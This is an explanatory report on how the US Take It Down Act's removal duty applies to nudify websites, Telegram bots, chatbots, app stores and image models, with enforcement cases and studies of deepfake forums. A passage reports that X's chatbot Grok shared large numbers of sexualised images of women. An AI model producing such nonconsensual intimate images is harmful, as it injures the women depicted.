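A nudify bot on Telegram involves two services, the bot and Telegram itself. The FTC counts messaging services as covered platforms and warns that intimate content may appear in messages. On its reading, Telegram would need a removal procedure that covers the bot's pictures, but a court might not agree that a private chat is a "forum".

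The bot is probably an online service or application in its own right. But if the messaging company stores the conversation, the bot's operator may host nothing and be in the same position as a website that deletes its output. The case against the operator is much stronger if the bot posts its pictures to a group, where every member can see them.

**Chatbots on social networks.** X is a covered platform because it is a forum for user-generated content. If its chatbot, Grok, posts a fake nude in a public thread, X must remove it after a valid request. This duty applies even if the chatbot's post is not user-generated, because it covers any nonconsensual intimate image published on a covered platform, whoever made it.

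Ding and colleagues point out that Grok is also available through its own website and mobile app. If these are separate services, as Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan's reading suggests, a court would have to apply the definition of a covered platform to each. A private conversation with a chatbot is hardly a forum, so the FTC would need to show that supplying NCII was a regular part of that service's business. Feiner cites a New York Times analysis finding that Grok shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. That volume would help the FTC, but many of the images may not count as NCII under the Act, and the figure covers only images shared on X before the restrictions of January 2026.

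A downloadable AI model is not a website, service or app, and someone who runs it on their own computer sends no pictures back to its developer. The website that distributes the model may be a covered platform because its users upload content there, but the removal duty applies to images, not to software that can make them. Ding and colleagues cite research that found almost 35,000 "deepfake" variants of image models, most of them sexual, on developer sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai. If the page for one of these models displayed a fake nude as a sample, the woman shown could have that image removed, but the model could stay on the site.

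Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, that nudify apps are largely built on an openly available image model, usually Stable Diffusion 1.5. A company that runs this model for paying customers may therefore have to offer a removal procedure, but someone who downloads it can make the same pictures at home without involving a covered platform.

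## What the duty to remove images requires, and what it can do for a victim

Section 3 of the Take It Down Act lets a person shown in an intimate image have a platform remove it within two days. This can help a great deal when the image is on a social network or in a group chat. It doesn't remove copies on people's phones, and a nudify company could fully follow the removal procedure and still sell fake nudes.

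### The procedure, step by step

A covered platform must first tell people that it has a removal procedure. The statute requires this notice to be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, and to explain the platform's responsibilities and how to send a request. The platform can provide the notice through a prominent link to another page.

The request has to be in writing and contain:

- a physical or electronic signature of the person shown, or of someone authorised to act for them;
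- enough information for the platform to find the image;
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform determine this; and
- contact details.

Orrick notes that a parent or guardian may be able to sign for a child. The Act does not require proof of identity, a police report or a sworn statement. A request can therefore be completed in a few minutes, which helps a frightened teenager but also makes it easy to submit a false one.

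The platform must act on a valid request "as soon as possible" and within 48 hours. Weekends count, so the deadline for a request that arrives on Friday evening is Sunday evening. The same deadline applies to the search for known identical copies.

The Act lists what a request must contain but does not define "valid". ZwillGen sees two possible readings. A request might be valid if it contains all the required information, even if the platform has not checked the claim. Or it might be valid only if the image really is NCII, which the platform would have to judge for itself. The difference matters when, for example, a man says his former girlfriend agreed to the publication of a video and she denies it. It matters less for a nudified picture of a private person, since few people agree to the publication of a fake nude of themselves.

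The Act also protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. The protection applies where facts or circumstances make the unlawful publication "apparent", which ZwillGen takes as a sign that Congress expected platforms to look at more than the request form. A platform that refuses a request has no equivalent protection, and a wrongful refusal could lead to a civil penalty. A wrongful removal will usually do no more than annoy a user. National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) suggests that companies may want to favour early removal because refusals are not protected.

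### What the FTC only recommends

In his letters of 11 May to the large platforms, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson mixed the Act's requirements with his own advice. Someone who reads only the letters could easily mistake some of the advice for law.

| Feature | What the Act requires | What Ferguson added |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the procedure | Clear, conspicuous and in plain language | It may need to be on the home page and wherever intimate content might appear |
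| Requests from people without an account | Not mentioned, but anyone shown in an image may send a request | Consider an easy way for them to do so |
| A report button on the image itself | No | Consider one |
| A tracking number for each request | No | Platforms should provide one |
| Telling the person what happened to the request | No | Build this into the procedure, with reasons if the image stays up |
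| Known identical copies | Reasonable efforts to find and remove them | People need not report each duplicate |
| Hashing to block the image if someone posts it again | No | Consider it |
| Sharing hashes with other platforms | No | Consider it, through a nonprofit service |

Ferguson also told the companies that they "must make it easy" to submit a request. Under the Act, only the notice has to be easy to read. Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* describes this part of his letter as guidance that goes beyond the plain text of the statute.

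Of the advice, the part about accounts has the strongest case for being legally required. Congress let any "identifiable individual" in an image request its removal, whether or not she uses the platform, so a site that accepts requests only from its members arguably has no procedure for everyone else. Account requirements also raise practical problems. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, points out in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* (2025) that a victim in distress may have to register before she can report anything, and that on sites that verify ages she may also have to hand over sensitive personal information. Branum also wants victims to be able to report an image without opening it.

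A tracking number could help a victim prove when the 48 hours for removal began. Without one, she and the platform may disagree about which of several pictures she reported, and when.

### Copies, edited copies and hashes

Platforms usually search for copies by comparing hashes. An exact hash depends on every byte of the file, so identical copies have the same hash, but changing a single pixel or saving the picture at a lower quality produces a completely different one. Exact hashes almost never match two different files by accident, but they are very easy to evade.

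A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. One simple method shrinks the picture to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares and records a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others, giving a string of 64 digits. A new filter or a slight crop might change three or four digits, so a platform that accepts up to five differences as a match would still recognise the edited copy. If it allowed 15 differences, it would catch copies that had been edited more heavily, but it would also match more unrelated pictures.

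The Act requires a search only for "known identical copies". A screenshot of a fake nude can look the same as the original, but it is a different file, so a platform that compares exact hashes will miss it. A court could decide that the "reasonable efforts" the Act requires include perceptual hashing, since the technique is widely available. Orrick advises companies to consider it and describes the meaning of "reasonable efforts" as unclear. A copy that has been cropped, mirrored and covered with a caption is hard to call identical in any sense, so the platform probably has no duty to look for it until the victim reports it separately.

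A second fake made from the same photograph is a new image, and the platform has no duty to search for it. Perceptual hashing might still detect it, because the face, pose and background have not changed. For the same reason, hashing might also flag the original clothed photograph.

In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Stanford's Riana Pfefferkorn questions whether even the limited search that the Act requires is constitutional. She points out that the federal law on child sexual abuse material requires platforms to report what they find but, for constitutional reasons, does not require them to search for it.

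Each platform has to search only its own service. If the same picture is on four platforms, the victim needs to make four requests, unless the platforms share hashes. StopNCII.org, a free service that the Revenge Porn Helpline operates, lets an adult choose the picture on her own phone or computer. According to the FTC's consumer advice, the service computes the picture's hash, or "digital fingerprint", and sends only that to participating platforms, which look for matches and block them. The main limits are that platforms join voluntarily and the victim needs a copy of the picture.

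### One student's request

Suppose a 16-year-old hears from a friend that a classmate has run a photo from her Instagram through a nudify tool and posted the result in a group chat with 40 members. She isn't in the chat and has never seen the picture.

She first has to describe the picture well enough for the chat service to find it. The name of the group, the classmate's username and the time of the post may be enough, and her friend can supply all of them. The friend would be unwise to save the picture as evidence, because the laws on child sexual abuse material can apply to mere possession.

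The student or her mother sends the form at 8 p.m. on Monday. The service has until 8 p.m. on Wednesday to remove the post and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, such as any that members forwarded to other chats. The service might dispute whether the Act covers a private chat, though a chat with 40 pupils is much more public than a message to one person. A large company would probably rather delete the picture than argue.

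Disappearing messages and encryption could still keep her from getting the picture removed. Indicator notes that many AI-made fakes circulate as disappearing messages in private groups that the victims can't access. The picture may be gone from the chat before she hears of it, and some members may already have saved it. If the chat has end-to-end encryption, the service can't read the messages to find the picture. Her friend might then have to report it from inside the chat, if the app lets users send the company a readable copy.

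The nudify tool is harder to deal with. She has to find out which one the classmate used, and he may refuse to tell her. The site may have no procedure for removal requests. If it has one, she must identify a picture she has never seen, which may never have had a public web address. A valid request must also include her signature and contact details, so she would be giving her name to a business that sold a fake nude of her. If the company deleted its copy after delivering the image, it can truthfully reply that it has nothing to remove.

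Next, she can turn to TakeItDown.ftc.gov, the government's complaint site. She can report the nudify site immediately if she can't find a removal procedure or the procedure doesn't work, according to an FTC alert. She can report the chat service only after 48 hours have passed without a removal. Her mother, or anyone else with her permission, can also file the complaint.

The FTC explains in a video guide to the site that people use the form to report which platform their complaint concerns, where the image is and what happened when they tried to have it removed. One report can cover up to five images on the same platform, and they don't need to list duplicates. Personal details are optional at this stage. They can download a copy of the report at the end.

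The FTC's alert explains that only platforms can remove the picture, and the agency's role is to make them comply. The agency refers people to the local police and the FBI for action against the classmate, who may have committed a crime.

Because she is under 18, she can also use *Take It Down*, a service run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children that has the same name as the Act. It is for nude or sexual pictures of people taken before they turned 18. The service could help stop the picture from spreading to other participating sites, and Ferguson's letters encouraged platforms to share hashes of minors' images with it.

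If everything works, the picture is out of the chat by Wednesday evening. That is better than what happened to Elliston Berry, whose fake nudes stayed on Snapchat for eight and a half months. But the classmate still has his copy, and so does anyone else who saved it. He can post it on another service, where she would have to start again, or upload the same Instagram photograph to the tool and get a new picture.

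Qiwei Li, a University of Michigan researcher who has interviewed survivors about reporting such images, thinks the Act does not address the burden on survivors. They must still search for the images, document them, report them, check whether they have been removed, and repeat all of this when the images reappear on a new website, Li told Hindi (2026) in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*. AI adds to this work because, as Pfefferkorn observes, it can rapidly produce many distinct images of the same person, each of which may need its own request.

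She nevertheless thinks the procedure could do a lot of good. One harm that victims described in her research was the fear that an employer, a college or a new partner would search for their name and find the pictures. Removal from the large public platforms would do more to address that fear than to help the student with her group chat.

### A nudify company that complies fully

If one of the 12 companies did everything Section 3 requires, it would put a conspicuous link on its home page and write a short explanation in plain language. It would set up a form with fields for the required information and have somebody read the requests every day. Within 48 hours of a request that identified a picture on its servers, the company would delete the picture and any identical copies it knew of. These steps would end the only violation the FTC specified in its letter.

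The customer who ordered the picture would already have downloaded it. He could order another from the same photograph as soon as the company deleted the first, and Section 3 would not prohibit the company from selling it to him. The Act does not require a platform to close his account, tell the woman who he is or refuse to process her photograph in future.

Ferguson's voluntary measures would do little to change this. He advised platforms to hash the images they had removed so that nobody could post them again. A nudify tool produces a slightly different body each time, so hashes of old fakes may not match the next one. To block new fakes, the company would have to hash the clothed photographs that customers upload, or refuse any face that someone had reported. Either measure would help victims considerably, but neither the Act nor Ferguson's letter mentions it.

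The duty to remove images could affect sites with public galleries more. These sites may use their customers' pictures to attract visitors, and a steady flow of removal requests could empty the gallery. But women would first have to discover that their images were there. A company could also avoid the requests by closing the gallery and deleting every picture after delivery, and it would keep the tool and most of its income.

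### Whether the forms exist, and whether they work

Indicator checked the forms and menus of 16 apps and digital platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline, it had found some way to report AI-made NCII on all of them except Apple's App Store, which let logged-in users report an app for "pornography" but had no option for fake nudes. Apple did not respond to Indicator's questions. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), published three days after the deadline, reported that all the major platforms had set up mechanisms, so Apple may have added one by then, or Axios may have applied a looser test.

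Some of the forms were hard to find. Bluesky, a social network, put its option for deepfakes under "Adult content" and showed it only to people who had logged in. Snapchat's app had no option specific to deepfakes, while X's app had one that mentioned the Take It Down Act. Indicator found no link that worked without an account for five of the 16 platforms, although two of the five said new ways to report would open on 19 May. Rachel Keels, a master's student at Cornell Tech, found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the platforms' own forms down the search results.

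Indicator checked only whether the forms existed. Li and colleagues tested whether X acted on reports, though before the Act's removal duty applied. To avoid using pictures of real victims, they made 50 realistic nudes of people who do not exist, posted them on X and reported them while posing as the people shown. They reported 25 as copyright infringements and 25 under X's own policy against non-consensual nudity. Within 25 hours, X had removed all the images reported for copyright infringement. It removed none of the others during the three-week study.

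Li concluded that X responds to legal pressure and not to its own policies. The experiment is small and covers one platform, but the difference is too large to be chance. The result is encouraging for the Act, which sets a legal deadline for requests that X could otherwise ignore. But copyright law may exert more pressure. A platform that ignores copyright notices risks ruinous damages in lawsuits from the owners, whereas only the FTC can enforce Section 3, and it has limited staff and chooses its cases.

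Better evidence has been slow to appear. The FTC was still inviting complaints on 23 September, in its alert *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), but it does not seem to have published how many it has received. The Act does not require platforms to publish anything. On the day the duty took effect, Pfefferkorn asked platforms to use the transparency reports that many already issue to publish the number of requests, the share they rejected, the average time to removal and the number of images they later restored. She thought the end of 2026 was a reasonable date for the first figures. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether platforms are meeting the deadline or how much lawful material they are removing to meet it.

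### False requests and the missing right of reply

Civil liberties groups opposed the removal duty while Congress was debating it. So did the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, despite its work for victims. The initiative called the provision "highly susceptible to misuse" and thought it would probably be counterproductive for victims, according to Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos*.

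Critics' main complaint is that the Act does nothing to deter false requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in a review of the law that people could use it in bad faith to remove satire, journalism and political speech. The Act sets no penalty for a dishonest request, and the person who posted the image has no right to appeal or have it restored. US copyright law, which also has a notice-and-takedown system, makes people liable for knowingly false notices and lets the uploader file a counter-notice. The platform can then restore the material unless the complainant sues.

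Supporters also cite copyright law. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) argues in *TAKE IT DOWN Act Now Law!* that the new procedure resembles the copyright one, "which means we already know it works". The experiment on X supports this as far as speed is concerned, but critics worry about abuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, quoted by the free-speech group FIRE, argues that people have widely abused the copyright system to censor legitimate speech, even with its safeguards. According to NAAG, both the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative and the libertarian Cato Institute found the Act worse than copyright law in this respect.

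A stronger reply is that delay harms victims. The National Network to End Domestic Violence argues in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* that slow removal worsens the harassment, distress and threats to a victim's job and safety, and that many survivors face a long and often fruitless process across several platforms. The Act's sponsors made much the same case when the duty took effect, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). A counter-notice that put an image back online while the two sides argued could seriously harm a victim. But Congress could have penalised knowingly false requests without that risk, and it's hard to see what victims would have lost. Branum warns that abusive requests could also damage trust in the Act as a remedy for the people it is meant to help.

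This objection has little force against nudify tools. If someone falsely claims to be the woman in a picture and gets a nudify site to delete it, the deleted picture is usually still a fake nude of someone who never agreed to it. The exception is a picture that a customer made of himself or a consenting partner, which he can make again.

### Lawful pictures

Section 3 does not repeat the criminal provisions' exemptions for matters of public concern and voluntary exposure. Civil liberties organisations complained about the omission in a February 2025 letter to senators, quoted in Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*, and called the removal system "likely unconstitutional".

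FIRE fears that platforms will remove family beach photographs and pictures of sports teams. The Act doesn't require this, because those pictures are not intimate visual depictions, but the worry is that a platform with thousands of requests, two days for each and no penalty for removing too much will not look closely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation expects some companies to rely on automated filters, and small sites to comply without investigating. Pfefferkorn thinks that transgender people and sex workers whose pictures are consensual are particularly exposed to malicious reports. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship", while accepting that NCII is a serious and gendered harm.

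Some victims may benefit from this carelessness. Pfefferkorn expects people to ask platforms to remove fake bikini pictures even though the Act does not cover them, and platforms may well comply, either by mistake or under their own rules.

These concerns are about social networks, video sites and discussion forums, where intimate fakes are mixed with an enormous amount of lawful material. A nudify site contains very little lawful speech that could be lost.

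### Encrypted messages

A provider of end-to-end encrypted messaging can't see what its users send, so it may receive removal requests it can't carry out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation fears that some providers will respond by abandoning encryption so they can monitor conversations.

The Act's wording gives a partial answer. A valid request has to contain enough information for the platform to locate the image, and the FTC can act only against a failure to "reasonably comply". A company that cannot read any of its users' messages could argue that no request can meet the first condition, and that reasonable compliance does not include weakening everyone's privacy. But Congress excluded email and not encrypted messaging, and Ferguson listed messages among the places where intimate content might appear without mentioning encryption, so a cautious provider has some reason to worry. The student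 in the example does too, because her picture would stay in the chat if the company's argument succeeded.

The operator of an ordinary nudify website cannot make this argument, because the site has to process the photograph to make a nude image from it. The same is true of the operator of a nudify bot on a messaging service, even if the service itself can't read the chat.

### Enforcement that favours friends of the government

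President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill "for myself too", saying that nobody got treated worse online than he did. Critics still quote the remark, fearing that the FTC, which has only Republican commissioners, will pursue companies the administration dislikes and leave its allies alone. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, quoted in *Why a new anti-revenge porn law has free speech experts alarmed*, accused the agency's chairman of promising to punish platforms on ideological grounds. Pfefferkorn told Indicator that X might face few consequences whether it complied or not, while companies with less political protection would hurry to show that they were trying to comply.

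The women's group UltraViolet welcomed parts of the law but judged that its risks outweighed its benefits in the long term. It said some of the president's closest allies were among the worst offenders in hosting sexual deepfakes and even profiting from them.

Supporters can point to the votes of both parties in Congress and to the fact that Ferguson sent X the same reminder as Meta and Reddit. The reminder is weak evidence of fairness, since the agency could send it with little effort and without accusing anyone. A better test would be whether the FTC acts on a well-documented complaint against X as readily as on one against a smaller network.

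Unlike the objections about speech and encryption, this one also applies to nudify tools. The FTC wrote to only 12 companies in a trade with well over a hundred websites. It may have chosen the largest companies, or those with a working email address. Because the agency has not named the recipients, outsiders cannot check which companies it passed over, or whether any of the letters concerned a general chatbot such as Grok.

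## Whether pressure on operators and their suppliers works

Pressure on nudify companies has closed some websites and removed some apps, often because a domain registrar or an app store cooperated. No study has yet found that this pressure reduced the number of fake nudes people make. The FTC's May 2026 letters had produced no public result by early December.

### The 12 companies since May 2026

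The ABA Journal described the recipients as unnamed when it reported on the letters, and more than six months later neither the FTC nor the press appears to have identified any. No company has publicly said it received a letter, and there are no reports of a recipient adding a removal form, blocking American visitors or closing. No FTC lawsuit under Section 3 of the Take It Down Act has become public.

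The FTC may still have acted, since it normally keeps investigations confidential until it files or settles a case. Some recipients may also have quietly added a form, which would have ended the only violation the letter specified. Because the recipients' names are secret, someone who notices that a nudify site has gone offline can't tell whether its operator had received a letter.

The FTC's more recent public work on the Act has been educational. In October it announced *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026), a December event for librarians.

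Prosecutors have been more visible. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that in September New York authorities seized 12 websites with sexual deepfakes of celebrities. District Attorney Alvin Bragg said the sites used the likenesses of 1,200 people. The sites seem to have published finished fakes, as CFAKE did, so the seizures are a poor guide to what would work against a company that makes fakes to order.

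### Finding someone to sue

Punishing people who use a nudify tool doesn't shut it down. In the summer of 2024, a Spanish juvenile court sentenced 15 pupils to a year of probation over fake nudes of their classmates, but the tool they had used was still online, Fortune (2024) reported. To act against a tool, a victim or agency has to find out who runs it.

Identifying operators and serving them with court papers can take a long time, even for a public authority. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024), filed in August 2024 against the operators of 16 nudify sites, named five companies and one man as defendants, along with 50 "Does", placeholders for people the city hoped to identify later. The sites were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. The city needed seven more months to name further owners. It was still trying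 to serve one of them, Gaofan Xu, in February 2026, almost a year after adding him to the case.

Victims have fewer means of investigation, and a fake nude usually carries no mark that links it to the site that made it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). The plaintiffs who sued over fake nudes of students at Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania could name the AI companies only as unidentified defendants. In another case, a New Jersey teenager knew that the tool was ClothOff, and in 2025 she sued the British Virgin Islands company that she says operates it. But even a plaintiff who can name the company must serve it with court papers, persuade an American court that it has jurisdiction, and find assets to collect from.

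The FTC has better tools than a private plaintiff because it can demand records from American companies that host a site or process its payments, and those records may show who pays the site's bills. But the agency's template for the nudify letters used an email address as its example of a recipient's contact details, so staff may have had little more than an email address for some of the 12 companies.

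Collecting a penalty abroad would be harder still. An American judgment has no automatic effect in another country, and courts in many countries refuse to enforce penalties owed to a foreign government, although they may enforce compensation awarded to a victim. The $53,088 maximum penalty in the FTC's letter is therefore a serious threat mainly to operators with money or business partners in the United States.

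An operator can also keep copies of a site, called mirrors, at several addresses. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) describes a large forum for sexual images that has several mirrors, multiple domain registrars and a changing set of companies listed as the owners of its domains. Its records point to Belize. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no formal way to request removal of an image. The forum publishes images rather than selling a nudify tool, but a tool's operator could use the same methods. On Reddit in October 2025, a customer of a nudify bot that had vanished from Telegram hoped it would return, because another bot had come back after earlier takedowns.

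### What San Francisco's lawsuit achieved

San Francisco's case is the best available test of direct action against nudify sites. City attorney David Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*) that it began when two of his lawyers, both mothers of teenage daughters, read an article about girls victimized by nudified images.

Chiu sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets government lawyers sue businesses that break other laws. He accused the operators of violating state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, "revenge pornography" and child pornography, and asked the court to stop them from running these sites or creating similar ones. Unlike the FTC, he did not have to show that a nudify site was a covered platform, and adding a removal form would not have met his demands.

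He also had useful evidence of what the sites were for. One advertised that there was no point wasting time on dates with a woman when customers could use the site "to get her nudes". Advertising like this would help the FTC too.

In June 2025, the San Francisco City Attorney announced that 10 of the most-visited sites were "offline or no longer accessible in California" (*City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). The announcement did not give a number for each outcome. If a site blocks only visitors from California, a customer in Texas can still use it to make a fake nude image of a woman in San Francisco.

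Some of the closures depended on suppliers. The city said some domain registrars, which sell web addresses, and registries, which administer them, had been willing to help take sites down. This can work even when the operator is unknown, although the operator may then move to a new address.

The first judgment came on 30 May 2025, nine months after the city sued. Briver LLC, which allegedly ran two of the sites, agreed to pay $100,000 in penalties and accepted a permanent injunction against operating any website that makes nonconsensual deepfake pornography. The penalty is less than twice the maximum for a single violation given in the FTC's letter. Before closing, the two sites let customers make fake nudes of children as well as adults.

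By February 2026, the city had served eight defendants and settled with two, Briver and Richard Tang. Chiu expected default judgments against at least three companies that had not defended the case. A default judgment may not bring in any money, but the city could show the order to registrars and hosting companies and ask them to cut off the sites.

Chiu's count of closed sites had risen to 11, only one more than in June, and he again said they were shut "at least in California". Meanwhile the case had grown to cover 22 sites. Visits to the leading nudify sites rose slightly during 2025, so customers evidently had other sites to use. Visits might have risen faster without the lawsuit, but there is no comparison to test this.

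Legal experts warned that the case could lead to wider First Amendment challenges, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025). Defendants who settle or never appear don't raise those challenges, so the city's results so far are little evidence of how its claims would fare against a well-funded opponent.

The San Francisco case suggests that FTC action against operators can get results, but slowly. The city started with a formal lawsuit and a broader complaint, and still waited nine months for its first judgment. An FTC investigation that began in May 2026 may well not have reached a court by December.

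### Advertisers and the companies that sell them space

In 2025 Meta sued the developer of CrushAI, a nudify service that had run more than 8,000 ads on Facebook and Instagram in two weeks, according to TechSpot. The suit did not stop other nudify services from advertising with Meta.

In September 2026, Chiu wrote to Meta about the 332 advertisements that the Tech Transparency Project had found on its platforms (*Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2026). Of these, 298 led to apps that generate images or videos, and the group had verified that 182 led to apps that could nudify people or put them into sex videos. Meta had replied that 73 of the advertisements did not violate its standards. It had sometimes removed one advertisement but decided an identical one could stay.

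The group searched for the worst material, so its count can't show whether nudify advertising as a whole rose or fell after the CrushAI suit. But Meta had options besides suing advertisers one at a time. The company says it reviews every advertisement before it runs, and some of those the group found came through Meta's authorised resellers in China, whose contracts it could presumably end. Chiu asked Meta to explain within 28 days how the advertisements had passed review and how it deals with repeat offenders and advertising partners.

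### Apple, Google and 13 apps

In April, Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reported that Apple and Google still offered nudify apps despite having long banned them. On 16 July, Chiu sent the two companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, eight in Apple's App Store and five on Google Play. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reported the demand the next day.

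Most of the apps presented themselves as face-swapping tools. Chiu argued that the two companies were "aiding and abetting" illegal sales of deepfake pornography by hosting the apps, processing payments and keeping a share of the money. He wanted them to remove the apps, stop handling payments for the developers and regularly check for replacements. He gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply and warned of penalties of at least $25,000 per violation.

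Google said it had removed all five apps. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, Apple said it had removed three, was ending their developers' accounts and had told four more developers to fix violations or face removal. That accounts for seven of Apple's eight apps. Both companies responded within about a day, while San Francisco had spent months trying to find some of the website operators.

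Apple and Google are easy to find, and both have money and a reputation to lose in California. Chiu also gave them a list of apps, which was much easier to act on than a general request to enforce their own rules. The FTC's letters each named a platform and a missing procedure, but they went to companies that may have no American address and little reputation to protect.

The list was also short, so although the named apps were removed quickly, customers still had plenty of others. TechSpot describes a study by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown who found 420 face-swap apps in the two stores and tested 155 of them. About 70% of those, or some 108 apps, had no technical safeguard to stop users from putting a face on a nude image, and none openly advertised itself as a nudify app. The Tech Transparency Project tested the stores again in October and still found many apps that could undress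 people.

### The end of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down on 5 May 2025. The site said it was closing because a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. The House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. NPR suggested a connection, but nobody has confirmed that the bill prompted the supplier's decision.

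The supplier closed the site without a trial, a penalty or a removal request. But MrDeepFakes had opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. Princeton University researchers Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore studied whether people made and shared fewer fakes after MrDeepFakes closed, or moved elsewhere.

The researchers counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan's "Adult Requests" board and two large sites for sexual images. They called those two sites Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They treated the House vote and the closure of MrDeepFakes as a single event because the two happened too close together to separate.

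The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the event. Suppose that before the event, the number of posts in a site's deepfake section moved like a mixture of 60% of one ordinary pornography section and 40% of another. The researchers can follow the same mixture after the event to estimate how many posts the deepfake section would have had without it. The apparent effect is the gap between that estimate and the real number of posts.

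They then repeated the calculation for each ordinary section, as if the event had targeted that section. If the deepfake section departs from its estimate more sharply than any other section does, the gap is less likely to be due to chance.

| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap after the event | Rank among sections compared | p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
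| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

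The p-value here is the share of sections that diverged at least as sharply as the one being studied. Only ten sections could be compared on 4chan, so the p-value could not have been lower than 0.10, however strong the effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

The extra posts equal roughly half of the average weekly total in Website A's deepfake section over the study, about a third on the 4chan board and a ninth in Website B's AI section. Website B's other two sections showed no clear change.

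The researchers read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts on the 4chan board and classed 86.1% as requests for sexual fakes. Users often described the women targeted as their girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

### How far the resilience study reaches

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mostly moved activity to other sites. Their data are convincing evidence that activity on these three sites did not collapse, but weaker evidence that users moved there from MrDeepFakes, because they did not track individual users across sites.

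The size of the increase is also hard to explain by relocation alone. MrDeepFakes had 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of around 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times that average. Posts on the two sites may not be equivalent, and MrDeepFakes was probably busier at the end than its average, but much of the growth must have come from elsewhere.

If better AI tools made fakes easier to produce during 2025, posts about fakes would have grown faster than posts in ordinary pornography sections, regardless of what Congress or a service provider did. A synthetic control built from ordinary pornography can't remove that effect.

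The timing raises other doubts. Activity on Website A began to diverge from the estimate in March, before the House vote. Users may have anticipated the American law, or reacted to the 16 March deadline for websites to assess the risk of illegal content under Britain's Online Safety Act. When the researchers started the event on that date instead, the gap in posts was similar, at 762.7 a week, but they could not tell which law, if either, was responsible. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the vote. On Website B, users choose their own labels, so a change in labelling could look like a change in what they posted.

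The study's data end in September 2025, which is its most important limit for assessing the FTC's letters. The first conviction under the Act came in April 2026, and platforms did not have to remove images under Section 3 until May 2026. The study therefore tested the effects of the prospect of a law and the loss of one large site, but not of FTC enforcement of a removal duty.

It also covered places where people share or request fakes, often for free. A nudify company needs paying customers and a way to collect their money, so pressure on its suppliers could hurt it more than it would hurt a forum of volunteers. But a customer who loses one nudify site can probably find another more easily than a forum can rebuild its membership.

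4chan gives some reason to doubt that the letters will work. The site displays American contact information and explains how to submit a removal request under the Take It Down Act, so it seems to offer the kind of procedure that the FTC accused the nudify companies of lacking. The researchers still found thousands of requests for fakes there. Posts also disappear within days, often before a victim could complete the removal process.

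### How people replace a tool they lose

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied how people on online forums learn to make sexual fakes and where they get the software. They collected 282,154 comments from a recurring discussion on another 4chan board and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all from 9 June to 21 November 2025. They read samples themselves, classified the rest with software, and did not view any images.

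4chan users mostly exchanged what they needed to make fakes on their own computers, especially LoRAs, which are small files that adapt an image model to a particular person or style. Guides that circulated there led to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women and none of men. The researchers identified 54 commercial nudify services that Reddit users promoted.

In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share image models, removed models that imitated real people. Mentions on 4chan of software and other resources rose briefly in July and August, and users complained that they now had to make and share celebrity models privately. The researchers suggest that the removals may have pushed this activity onto 4chan, but their data begin after the removals, so they can't compare the rise with earlier levels.

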